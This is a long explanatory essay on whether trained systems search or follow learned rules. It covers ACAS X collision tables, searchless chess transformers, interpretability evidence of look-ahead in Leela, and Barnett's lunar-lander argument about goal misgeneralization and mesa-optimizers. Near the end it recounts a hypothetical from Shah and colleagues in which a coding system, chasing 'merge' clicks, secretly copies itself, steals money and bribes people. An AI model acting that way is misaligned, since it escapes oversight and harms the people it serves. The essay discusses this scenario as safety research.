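A mistake in the model affects many table entries, so repeated lookups do not correct it. In the simplified version of ACAS X that Kochenderfer and colleagues use as an illustration, every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond. An alert with fewer than five seconds remaining would come too late, so the table gives "no alert" in those cases. If real pilots sometimes respond faster, all of these entries may be wrong. The full model allows for a wide range of delays.

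Pilots may also do the opposite of what the system advises. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS had advised one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, TCAS could have prevented the collision if it had detected this and advised the other crew to climb. A table can account for such cases if the model used to compute it gives them some probability, because the state includes how the aircraft are actually moving.

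ACAS X performed worse than TCAS in tests of approaches to parallel runways, which its designers had not explicitly modeled. It issued 10,363 alerts, compared with 7,580 for TCAS. Two aircraft on parallel approaches fly close together but normally stay on their own paths. The other aircraft's position and speed do not show that its pilot intends to stay on its path, and ACAS X looked up these states in its table like any others. Kochenderfer and colleagues suggest that the system may need additional information from the other aircraft.

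Earlier proofs about ACAS X assumed that the other aircraft would fly in a straight line. Cleaveland and colleagues instead treat the encounter as a game in which the other pilot may make the worst possible moves within certain limits. This makes the problem more like chess, where the table must allow for every reply. They prove that under certain conditions the first pilot always has a maneuver that prevents a near collision. They do not show that the ACAS X table always selects that maneuver, and no such guarantee is possible if the other aircraft is more maneuverable and its pilot keeps interfering.

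Sometimes the system gives no advice because of a rule outside the table. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, D.C., killing 67 people. The airliner's TCAS gave a general traffic warning about 20 seconds before the collision, but it could not advise a climb or descent. To avoid nuisance alerts, TCAS suppresses such advice when an aircraft is descending and less than 900 feet above the ground. Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, reports that ACAS Xa has the same limits. In a simulation of the accident, it gave the traffic warning eight seconds earlier than TCAS. When investigators lowered the limit to 300 feet in simulation, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90%.

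## Chess networks that choose a move without search

The ACAS Xu networks learned from a table that covered every listed state. No such table exists for full games of chess, so a chess network has to learn from a sample of positions and generalize to the rest. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well this can work. They evaluated positions with Stockfish, a chess engine that examines a huge number of possible continuations before it moves. They then trained a network to predict those evaluations without examining any continuations.

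### Learning from Stockfish's verdicts

Ruoss and colleagues downloaded 10 million games from Lichess and extracted about 530 million different positions. For each legal move in each position, Stockfish had 50 milliseconds to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion labeled moves, or about 29 per position, and took the equivalent of 24 years on a single processor.

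Stockfish reports its estimates in centipawns, or hundredths of the value of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues converted a score of $c$ centipawns into a winning chance, in percent, with the formula

$$\frac{100}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,c}}.$$

An advantage of one pawn corresponds to an estimated 59% chance of winning, and an advantage of three pawns to 75%. The network is trained to predict which of 128 equal intervals on this percentage scale contains each estimate. It is a transformer, the kind of network that most language models use. It receives the position as a row of 77 symbols and processes it in 16 layers. The largest version has 270 million parameters.

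Ruoss and colleagues compared three training targets, each with its own policy for choosing a move:

- **Action values.** The network receives a position $s$ and a move $a$, and predicts the winning chance $\hat Q(s,a)$. The policy runs the network once for every legal move and plays the move with the highest prediction.
- **State values.** The network receives only a position and predicts the winning chance of the player to move. The policy tries each legal move, evaluates the resulting position from the opponent's side, and plays the move that leaves the opponent with the lowest chance.
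- **Behavioral cloning.** The network receives a position and predicts which move Stockfish rated highest, by giving a probability to each of 1,968 possible moves. The policy plays the most probable one.

Only the behavioral cloning policy goes straight from a position to a move. A single run of the network gives the probability that Stockfish would choose each move, without estimating how good the move is. The other two policies compare moves one step ahead. In a typical position with about 30 legal moves, they run the network about 30 times and choose the move with the best score. The project's best-known results come from action values, so the "searchless" player in those results does compare its options, though only one move deep.

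A small network of 9 million parameters solved 83.3% of chess puzzles when trained to predict action values, 77.5% when trained to predict state values and 65.7% when trained by behavioral cloning. Much of this difference seems to come from the amount of training data, because each position supplies about 29 action values but only one best move.

### Strength with and without search

Chess players and programs have Elo ratings, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%, counting draws as half a point. On Lichess, the network with 270 million parameters reached 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level on that site, but only 2299 against other programs. Stockfish, given the same 50 milliseconds per legal move as when it labeled the training data, reached 2713 against programs, so it would score about 92% against the network.

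Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the nearly 600-point gap between the network's two ratings. People tend to resign when they are losing badly, while programs play on and give the network chances to spoil its win. Most people on Lichess rarely play against programs, so the two sets of ratings may not be comparable. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more severely than people do.

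Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks in *Beyond Search-Imitation* because nearly all the evidence from human opponents comes from fast online games. Ratings can also change with the choice of opponents. *CHSM8* (2026) rates the same networks against Stockfish, and the largest gets 2505, while a version with half as many parameters gets 2584.

Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program with the same basic design. Both have a policy network, which gives a probability to each move, and a value network, which predicts the result of the game. They normally use these networks with Monte Carlo tree search. In each simulation, the search follows promising moves from the current position to a new one, evaluates the new position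 with the networks and updates its estimates for the moves along the way. After all the simulations, the program plays the move it has explored most often.

| Player | How it chooses a move | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on Stockfish | one-step comparison | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy only | most probable move | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | one-step comparison | 1992 | 82.0% |
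| AlphaZero, full program | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | most probable move | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | one-step comparison | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, full program | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish | search, 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

Leela gains 126 rating points from one-step comparison and another 440 from the simulations. AlphaZero gains 215 and 478. The difference can become much larger with more computing time. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program rated 1,658 when it uses its policy alone and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, though the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points.

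The network trained on Stockfish also needed Stockfish's help to finish won games on Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues had labeled every forced mate as a 100% winning chance, whether it took three moves or thirty. In a completely won position, many moves therefore get the top score, and the network may start one winning plan, switch to another and never finish. An endgame table that recorded only wins, draws and losses would have the same problem. Ruoss and colleagues therefore checked whether the network's top five moves all scored above 99%. If they did, and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, Stockfish chose among the five by search.

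The network receives almost no information about earlier moves, so it cannot detect when a position has already occurred twice and a third occurrence would allow a draw. A separate rule identifies moves that would cause a third occurrence and assigns them a 50% chance of winning. The rule checks only the next move, so an opponent can still steer the game toward a forced repetition.

### Why memorized positions cannot explain the results

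The training set is large but contains only a tiny fraction of all chess positions. Legal positions with eight pieces alone outnumber those in the training set by about 70 million to one. Because openings repeat, 14.7% of the positions in a test set from new games also occurred in training, mostly from the first few moves. After those moves, almost every game reaches positions that nobody has played before.

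The puzzles give a clearer test, because only 133 of the 10,000 starting positions (1.33%) were in the training data. Even if the network solved all 133 from memory, it also solved about 9,400 others, for which a lookup table of the training data would have had no entry.

Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a transformer can learn an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based evaluation. Their results show that the network often gives answers similar to Stockfish's, but not that it finds them in a similar way. It might apply a very large number of rules about board patterns, without search, and still do well in new positions that contain familiar patterns.

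### Newer networks and practice without search

Later networks play better with much less computation. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer designed for the chessboard, with one internal representation for each of the 64 squares instead of a row of symbols. In a transformer, "attention" determines how strongly each representation draws on the others. Chessformer adjusts these strengths to the position on the board, so that a square with a rook on it, for example, can draw mainly on squares a rook's move away.

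The training data came from games that Leela played against itself, searching 600 positions per move. For each position in these games, the network learned to predict what share of the search went to each move. This resembles behavioral cloning, except that the network learns the whole distribution over moves instead of just the best one.

A chess network that goes straight from position to move can match or beat an older one that compares every legal move. The version of Chessformer with 191 million parameters is rated 2374 when it plays its most probable move. The older network, Ruoss and colleagues' largest, is rated 2299 in the same tournament and needs about 56 times as much computation per move. Chessformer solves 93.5% of the puzzles, and the older network solves 94.2%. Comparing all legal moves by predicted value still helps Chessformer, raising its rating to 2466 and its share of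 puzzles solved to 97.2%.

A trained network can sometimes judge a position better than a long search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024), an earlier report on Chessformer, describes a drawn game in which Leela built a fortress against Stockfish, a defensive setup that the stronger side cannot break. After examining 11 billion positions, Stockfish still rated its advantage at seven pawns, which would normally be an easy win. The network gave a draw a 76% probability and assigned 93% probability to the only move that held it.

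In another position, the network gave its highest probability, 37%, to a pawn advance that trapped a white rook. When Monroe and Chalmers removed a white pawn so that the trap no longer worked, the probability fell to under 5%. The network's output thus depended on the pawn that made the trap work, although a pattern rule that included that pawn could have produced the same change.

Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve Chessformer by letting it practice without search. They see two problems with imitating a program that searches. First, a move that the search explored often is not always the best one for a player who cannot search afterward. Second, the training games contain positions that a searching player reaches, but a searchless player makes different mistakes that lead to different positions, which is a familiar problem with imitation.

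In their training, the network plays itself and adjusts its move probabilities according to

$$A(s,a) = \bigl(1-v(s')\bigr) - v(s),$$

where $v$ is the predicted score for the player to move, between 0 and 1, and $s'$ is the position after move $a$. Suppose the network predicts 0.60 before a move and 0.35 for the opponent after it. The player's own prospects are now 0.65, so $A=0.05$ and training makes the move slightly more likely. Each update looks only one move ahead, and no tree search takes place.

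Training of this kind can quickly settle on a single move and stop trying others. Miłosz and colleagues therefore added a penalty for departing from the original network's probabilities. With $p_i$ for the original probability of move $i$ and $q_i$ for the new one, the formula is

$$\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

If the original network gives two moves probabilities of 60% and 40%, the penalty for changing them to 90% and 10% is 0.31, while the penalty for changing them to 99.9% and 0.1% is 2.09. The new network can favor one move strongly, but it receives a large penalty for nearly eliminating a move to which the original network gave a substantial probability.

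After about 2,000 training steps, the network solved 94.9% of 100,000 puzzles, up from 93.9%. On puzzles with a forced mate in four moves, its accuracy rose from 77% to 81%. Its playing strength hardly changed. The best version with this penalty gained about 17 rating points, give or take 8, and scored 52% in a 1,000-game match against the original. Miłosz and colleagues warn that even this small gain is probably an overestimate, since they picked the best of many versions.

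They also trained a network on puzzles alone. It solved 96.8% of the puzzles, more than any other version, but its rating was about 260 points lower and it lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original. This is probably because every puzzle contains a winning move, while most positions in a game do not, so a network trained only on puzzles may attack when it should make a quiet move.

### Unfamiliar boards and different goals

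Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested how a chess network handles positions unlike those in its training data. They took Ruoss and colleagues' data and removed about 2.5 million positions with unusual sets of pieces, such as three white queens or two white bishops on squares of the same color, which can arise in real games when pawns promote. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters on the remaining data by behavioral cloning.

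The network found the complete solution to 58.8% of the familiar kinds of puzzles and 54.7% of the puzzles with unusual sets of pieces. With 1,000 puzzles in each group, a gap of this size could be due to chance. The unfamiliar puzzles also had slightly shorter solutions, which may have made them easier. Still, the result does not suggest that performance drops sharply outside the training data.

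Other tests gave worse results. In one, the board contained two kings, two to four white rooks and up to 15 white knights, more knights than a player can have in a real game.

| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions from games | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| More pieces of one type than usual | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
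| Boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The network had to learn the rules from examples, as nothing prevented it from choosing an illegal move. Even on the crowded boards, nine in ten of its moves were legal, so it had learned how the pieces move more reliably than how to use them well. But agreement with Stockfish is an imperfect measure of quality. Many opening moves are about equally good, which makes Stockfish's first choice hard to match. On the crowded boards, White is so far ahead that moves outside the top ten may also win. The network clearly chooses differently from Stockfish on these boards, but the percentages do not measure how often its moves would turn a win into a draw or a loss.

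Whole games test the network more directly. Mészáros and colleagues entered it in three tournaments, each against five weakened versions of a search program. It came third of six in standard chess, fifth in Chess960, where the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, and last in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king. On Lichess, it was better than 48.5% of players in standard chess and 42.9% in Chess960, but only 8.4% in Horde. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that it did almost as well in Chess960 as in standard chess on Lichess because people also rely on familiar patterns and memorized openings. A search program works out its moves the same way from any starting position.

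These tests used a fairly weak network, with a Lichess rating of about 1550 in standard chess, so the results may not carry over to Chessformer or to networks that predict action values.

Ordinary Stockfish cannot play Horde, so the Horde result does not simply favor search. Black wins by capturing every white piece, but Stockfish is built to checkmate a king, which White does not have. Mészáros and colleagues had to use Fairy-Stockfish, a version that supports other rules. The network produced legal moves about 96% of the time and won some games, including 31 of its 250 as White. It did better as Black, perhaps because capturing pieces is also often useful in ordinary chess. Search helps a program adapt to a new starting position when the goal stays the same, but if the goal changes, someone must also supply the new one.

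### Signs of look-ahead inside Leela

A network that plays well without an external search program could still look ahead internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in Leela's policy network, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Like Chessformer, the network has a separate representation for each square, so researchers can see where it stores information.

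"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solves but a weaker network does not. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network chooses the knight move by looking ahead, it should contain information about the later rook move, and that information should affect its choice.

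To test this, Jenner and colleagues ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered board with a different best move. They then copied the internal numbers for one square in one layer from the second run into the first. If the probability of the correct move dropped sharply, those numbers had mattered. In the middle layers, the square of the player's *next* move, h4 in the example, was unusually important. On average, replacing its numbers in layer 10 had an effect large enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the unrelated squares was much smaller.

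A second experiment tested how this information reaches the first move. In layer 12, one attention head often passes information from the square of the later move to the square of the first. Jenner and colleagues set this connection to zero, changing just one of about 1.5 million attention values in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18% in the probability the network gives the correct first move.

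They also trained a small separate model to predict the player's next move from Leela's internal numbers. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of model trained on a network with random parameters. This accuracy alone would not show that Leela uses the information, but together with the two interventions it is strong evidence that Leela looks ahead, at least in these puzzles. Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose difficult positions and do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. They also did not test whether it compares several lines of play, which they would call search.

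Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests to longer sequences and found traces of the player's third and fourth moves, though the signal for the fourth was weak. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which Leela chose about half the time. Disturbing the square of a later move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. This suggests the network processes both lines and that they compete. Cruz acknowledges that the tests cannot settle whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

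In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the computation of a newer Leela network into simpler components and traced which ones contributed to each candidate move. Different moves mostly had separate pathways that ran in parallel. In one position, White could checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen, a move that even a one-move search would have found. The network gave it a probability of only 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture, at 35.8%. Lin and colleagues traced the mistake to components that put too much weight on a defensive weakness.

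Results from Ruoss and colleagues also provide some indirect evidence of look-ahead. When they varied the number of layers but kept the number of parameters the same, networks with two layers solved 54.7% of puzzles and networks with 16 layers solved 81.3%. Performance did not improve further with 32 layers. More layers could allow more steps of look-ahead, but they could also help a network recognize more complicated patterns.

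### Solutions that the last layers override

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025, revised November 2026) found that when Leela's policy network looks ahead and finds the right move, it often plays a different one. They adapted the logit lens, which skips the layers after a given one and feeds the intermediate results straight into the output stage, to show which move the network would have played if it had stopped at that layer.

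Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if a middle or late layer ranked the correct move first but the network's final output was a different move. Using selection criteria like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. In 87% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice. The network usually played a quiet move instead.

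The three look-ahead tests showed the same pattern on the forgotten puzzles as on the solved ones, with somewhat smaller effects. A separate model could predict the player's next move from Leela's internal numbers up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 97% of cases, Leela's value prediction was higher for the correct move than for the move it played. So the network contained the information needed to choose the correct move, but its policy output did not reflect it.

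Sandmann and colleagues attribute the forgotten puzzles to a learned preference for safe moves. In the late layers, the network puts increasing weight on protecting its own king and reducing the opponent's threats. When they changed the internal numbers of one late layer to reduce the weight it gave to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This supports their explanation, but the change does not completely isolate the override. On a general set of puzzles, it also let the network solve about a third of those that no layer had solved before, so it may make the network more aggressive in general, which helps in puzzles. The change also caused the network to fail 129 puzzles that it had previously solved.

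One possible explanation was that Leela's training had rewarded the safe moves. To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training data on the forgotten puzzles. On average, it spent 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, so if these positions had occurred in training, the network would have learned to play the solution. The network seems to have learned to prefer safe moves from more ordinary positions, where that preference is usually right, and wrongly applied it to rare ones.

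The last layer discards many brilliant sacrifices, but removing it would make the network weaker overall. In a tournament between versions that stopped at different layers, the full network was rated 2268, while the version without the last layer was rated only 1670.

Miłosz and colleagues found a related pattern in the newer network. In 71% of the puzzles it failed, the correct move was its second choice. Their training mainly raised such moves to first place. It recovered no solution to which the original network had given a probability below about 5%. They suspect that practice without search partly undoes the override, but they did not examine the layers to confirm this.

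### What "without search" means for these networks

For a chess network, "without search" usually means that no separate program explores a tree of moves while the network plays. The label fits Leela's policy network and the networks trained by behavioral cloning. It fits Ruoss and colleagues' strongest player less well, because that player compares all legal moves and uses Stockfish to finish some games it is already winning.

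Experiments on Leela give good evidence that it represents future moves, and weaker evidence that it processes several candidate lines at once. Nobody has shown that it searches internally, in the sense of scoring those lines against a common objective and picking the best. In the forgotten puzzles, the final choice often contradicts both the look-ahead and the network's own value prediction, which suggests that such a search doesn't always decide the move. A mixture of short look-ahead and learned preferences seems to fit the evidence better than pure search or pure pattern matching.

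Jenner and colleagues note that Ruoss and colleagues' network is similar to Leela's in design and strength and may also have learned to look ahead. Training it only on positions, moves and scores does not rule this out.

Any look-ahead inside these networks also has a fixed limit, because each run passes through the same number of layers however difficult the position is. In Miłosz and colleagues' tests, the original Chessformer solved 99.9% of mate-in-one puzzles but only 58.0% of mate-in-five puzzles. Giving it more time does not change its answer, whereas Leela's full program can continue its simulations, and with enough of them it solves the forgotten puzzles that its policy network gets wrong.

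## A lunar lander that follows the wrong rule without searching

It is still unclear how much the chess networks search internally. In January 2020, Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI safety, described an imaginary spacecraft simple enough that it clearly does not search. It chooses its thruster settings from a short list of rules, and it lands skillfully but in the wrong place.

### Three rules and a red landing pad

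Barnett starts from Lunar Lander, a simple game that researchers use to test reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The program earns its reward by landing on the pad, which is the ground between two flags. In Barnett's version, the pad is also red on every training map. Training may then produce a policy that looks for red ground and ignores the flags:

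```
repeat:
    find the red ground
    if it is to the left:     left thruster 45%, right thruster 50%
    if it is to the right:    left thruster 50%, right thruster 45%
    if it is directly below:  left thruster 35%, right thruster 35%
```

This structure selects a response for each case, and programmers call it a switch statement. To trace it, suppose the first two settings move the lander one column toward the weaker thruster without changing its height, and the third lets it sink one unit. (A real lander would need more rules to control its tilt and speed.) The lander starts above column 6 at height 4. The flags stand at column 3 on both maps, but on the new map the pad is blue and there is a red crater at column 8.

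| Step | Training map | New map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | red to the left, moves to column 5 | red to the right, moves to column 7 |
| 2 | red to the left, moves to column 4 | red to the right, moves to column 8 |
| 3 | red to the left, moves to column 3 | red below, sinks to height 3 |
| 4 | red below, sinks to height 3 | red below, sinks to height 2 |
| 5 | red below, sinks to height 2 | red below, sinks to height 1 |
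| 6 | red below, sinks to height 1 | lands in the crater |
| 7 | lands on the pad | |

The lander is equally skillful on both maps. If a gust blew it off course, a different rule would apply and bring it back. It never generates alternative settings, predicts where they would lead or scores the results, and it has no objective to score them against.

Barnett described the lander as mistaken about where the pad is, but added that this is only a figure of speech, because the program locates the red ground correctly. Better sensors would therefore not help. On a map without any red ground, none of the three conditions holds, so no thruster fires and the lander falls, which is a loss of skill. In the crater, the lander keeps its skill but goes to the wrong destination, a failure that researchers now call goal misgeneralization.

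### A term that leaves the lander out

The lander is not a mesa-optimizer, because it does not search. Barnett concluded that a safety concept limited to mesa-optimizers would miss failures like this one. Some researchers hope to build tools that find the objective inside a trained network, so that they can check it before anyone uses the network, but such a tool would find no objective in the lander.

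Barnett had made a similar argument in an earlier post, *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, about a small network in a maze with keys and chests. Training rewards the network for opening chests, and each chest takes a key. If heading for the nearest key usually leads to a reward, the network may learn to follow the wall until a key is in sight and then move toward it. An observer might think it plans how to collect as many keys as possible. According to Barnett, the network only selects at the end, when it picks the action with the highest output, which is at most a one-step comparison.

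He proposed the term "malign generalization" instead, which he credits to Hjalmar Wijk. It covers any case in which a system trained to produce one outcome produces another so bad that people would prefer the system to fail completely.

Barnett also argued that people can be dangerous but are not mesa-optimizers under the 2019 definition, since they rarely weigh more than three or four alternatives and have no explicit objective function. This part of his case is weaker. One commenter replied that terrorists surely search for plans. Another imagined a prisoner who lives an ordinary prison life for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour working on an escape. The guards have to treat this prisoner much like one who thinks only about escaping, so a little search can matter a lot even if habits explain nearly all other behavior.

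Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, sided with Barnett. He thought readers of the 2019 paper mostly worried about systems with an explicit search algorithm, world model and utility function. He wanted them to worry about any system that behaves as if it had a goal different from the one in training, which would include the lander. One of the paper's authors largely agreed, and said the claim he cared about was that a system's goals can differ from its reward, whether or not the system is an optimizer.

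### Do the rules hide an objective or a search?

Evan Hubinger, the 2019 paper's first author, replied that the lander example looked to him like ordinary optimization with an objective that depends on a switch statement. Barnett asked what objective someone would have if instructed to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. One can invent a function that rewards both, but it adds nothing to the instructions. One could likewise describe a calculator as maximizing the chance of giving whatever outputs its code produces. Hubinger found objectives with several parts natural enough, and expected that researchers could easily read a fixed switch statement inside a network. He worried more about systems whose objective changes through their own optimization.

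For the plain lander, Barnett seems to be right. The summary "it wants red ground" predicts the landing site on most maps, but it fails when something breaks. Suppose the left thruster delivers only half its power. If the red ground is to the right, the rule still sets the left thruster to 50% and the right to 45%. The left thruster then delivers only 25%, so the lander moves left, away from the red ground.

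The dispute about more capable agents is harder to settle. Barnett suggested that a switch statement could also call powerful routines, for instance to prove a theorem or compute the fastest route to Paris. A commenter objected that computing a route is search. Barnett agreed but replied that the error lay in the switch, not in the search it called. That is a fair point about the source of the failure, but the agent now uses search. If the switch misidentifies a crater as the landing pad and passes its position to a route planner, the whole system searches for ways to reach the wrong place, so it cannot show that a system without search would be dangerous.

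Hubinger thought that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk probably require optimization, though he was uncertain. The commenter who objected to the route example also asked why humans evolved to search if bundles of rules work just as well. In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah generally agreed with Barnett that powerful agents could follow rules of thumb instead of searching, but said that people with different intuitions had not found the argument convincing.

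Guided missiles suggest that a system can at least do great damage without search. *Selection vs Control* describes them as probably steering by explicit formulas, with a simple model that tracks the target, though its author is unsure about actual missiles. Such a missile would be deadly if it locked onto the wrong target, but it can do only the one thing its engineers designed it for, and Hubinger's doubt was about much broader abilities.

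### Trained networks that keep their skills

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced the first trained examples in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the video game CoinRun, a character has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made this failure much less common.

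The number of coins collected can hide the failure, because the character often runs into the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a network trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin was placed at random. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may only reflect the network's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also built Barnett's maze. It had twice as many chests as keys in training, and twice as many keys as chests in the test. The network routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in the inventory display in the corner of the screen.

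The team did not look for search inside these networks, and they write that their paper "does not demonstrate or address" mesa-optimization. The networks are feedforward, so information passes through them once per action, without loops. This does not rule out search, since Leela's policy network is also feedforward and shows signs of look-ahead.

One experiment by Langosco and colleagues gives indirect evidence about whether the CoinRun network searches. The network chooses actions and also estimates how much reward is still to come. This estimate was highest just in front of the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been. When they made the wall permeable, the network ran straight through it in all 114 trials. A network that chose its actions by this estimate should have stayed at the wall, so this one was apparently not searching for states with a high estimate, though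 it could have been searching by some other standard.

Their formal test for goal misgeneralization also considers only behavior. It compares how probable a path is for an agent heading toward some goal with how probable it is for a device following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid world, the test gave a policy that went to the goal's old position a probability above 99.9% of being an agent, and gave about 7% to one that got stuck when its starting point changed. It would probably classify Barnett's lander as an agent too.

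*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the failure without requiring an internal representation of a goal, and states that it can occur without explicit search. In one example, an agent has to visit colored spheres in the right order and learns to follow an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent kept following and did far worse than random play, even though it could observe its own negative rewards. In another example, the language model Gopher had seen sample dialogues in which it asked for the values of two unknown variables before answering. Asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" Both examples describe only behavior, so they do not show whether either system searched.

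Goal misgeneralization also occurs in programs that do compare options against an explicit objective. Shah and colleagues describe a flight-booking program that gives each flight the score

$$\theta_1\times\text{cost}+\theta_2\times\text{stops}+\theta_3\times\text{night},$$

where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise, and books the flight with the highest score. The customer's true weights are −1, −5 and −3. In one training example, she picks a nonstop night flight that costs 7 over two flights with one stop, a night flight that costs 4 and a day flight that costs 8. The weights 1, −5 and 2 fit this choice equally well, because they give her flight 9 points and the others 1 and 3. But a program with those weights will later pick the most expensive night flight among the nonstop ones. Here, at least, anyone can read the wrong objective and correct the two weights that are wrong.

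### Later experiments, with and without a look inside

More recent work on goal misgeneralization still relies mainly on behavioral evidence. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), the test levels of the keys game have at most three chests within reach, so a network that carries more than three keys is probably overvaluing keys. The researchers use this count to check that low scores come from a wrong goal and not from lost skill. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents from over 100 training pipelines in over 250 unfamiliar environments to test how well their behavior can be predicted from their training. Neither measurement can distinguish a network that searches from one that follows rules like the lander's.

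*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks inside a network that learned to solve game levels without a built-in planner. The researchers could read whole plans from the network's internal state, sometimes with a few wrong steps, and the way these plans formed suggested a search. The CoinRun network might also contain a search that nobody built in.

Agents with built-in planning can have this problem too. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that propose targets for themselves and estimate whether they can reach them. These agents may propose the wrong target, but unlike the lander, they have a component that evaluates targets and can reject it.

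### A language model built like a switch statement

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built language models that come close to Barnett's switch statement. They put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of easy multiple-choice questions, then trained a small model on 1,500 sample responses from two invented characters. Alice answers questions with label A correctly and refuses those with label B, while Bob does the reverse. The trained model responded as each character about half the time.

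In the idealized version, the model is a mixture of fixed policies $\pi_i$ with weights $w_i$, and reinforcement learning changes only the weights:

$$\pi_w(y\mid x)=\sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y\mid x),\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}.$$

If $r_i$ is the average reward of policy $i$ on the training questions and $\bar r=\sum_j w_j r_j$ is the average for the whole mixture, gradient ascent changes the parameters $\eta_i$ at the rate

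$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt}=w_i\,(r_i-\bar r).$$

Training increases the weight of policies that earn above-average reward relative to those that earn less. The formula does not include a policy's behavior on other questions, so training cannot correct that behavior.

The real model behaved similarly. After reinforcement learning on label A alone, it almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on label A and fell from 40% to zero on label B, although the questions were identical. Training on label B had the opposite effect. In one variant, the characters give the letter after the correct one instead of refusing, and training on either label again reduced performance on the other. A model that is consistently off by one letter presumably still works out the right answer.

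Retraining a model of this kind after each failure may not help for long. Another model had policies tied to the years 2024 to 2027. Training it on tasks from 2025 improved its results only for that year, and after further training on tasks from 2026, it still performed badly on tasks from 2027.

Barzdukas and colleagues infer the mixture from the model's outputs and do not test for internal search. They also installed the switch themselves and do not expect natural failures to resemble it closely.

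### Old skills and new plans

The lander shows that a policy can keep its skill and reach the wrong goal without any search. The trained networks make it plausible that this happens in practice, although this assumes that they do not search. Neither example shows that a policy without search could find new ways to reach a wrong goal.

Shah and colleagues' most alarming scenario depends on that ability. They imagine a programming system whose learned goal is to have people click "merge" on its code. For a long time, it does this by writing useful code. Then it works out that it could secretly copy itself to other computers, steal billions of dollars and bribe people to click. Its training never rewarded any of these steps, so it has to find them by thinking about what would lead to more clicks.

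Barnett's lander cannot do this. If a tall cliff stands between it and the crater, it flies into the cliff, because none of its three rules covers cliffs. A fourth rule could make it climb first, but a programmer or further training would have to supply it. A trained network may have rules general enough to handle some obstacles it has never met, much as Ruoss and colleagues' chess network solved thousands of unfamiliar puzzles. It is an open question whether such rules could ever produce a long and unfamiliar plan like the programming system's.

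## Language models described as tables of small circuits

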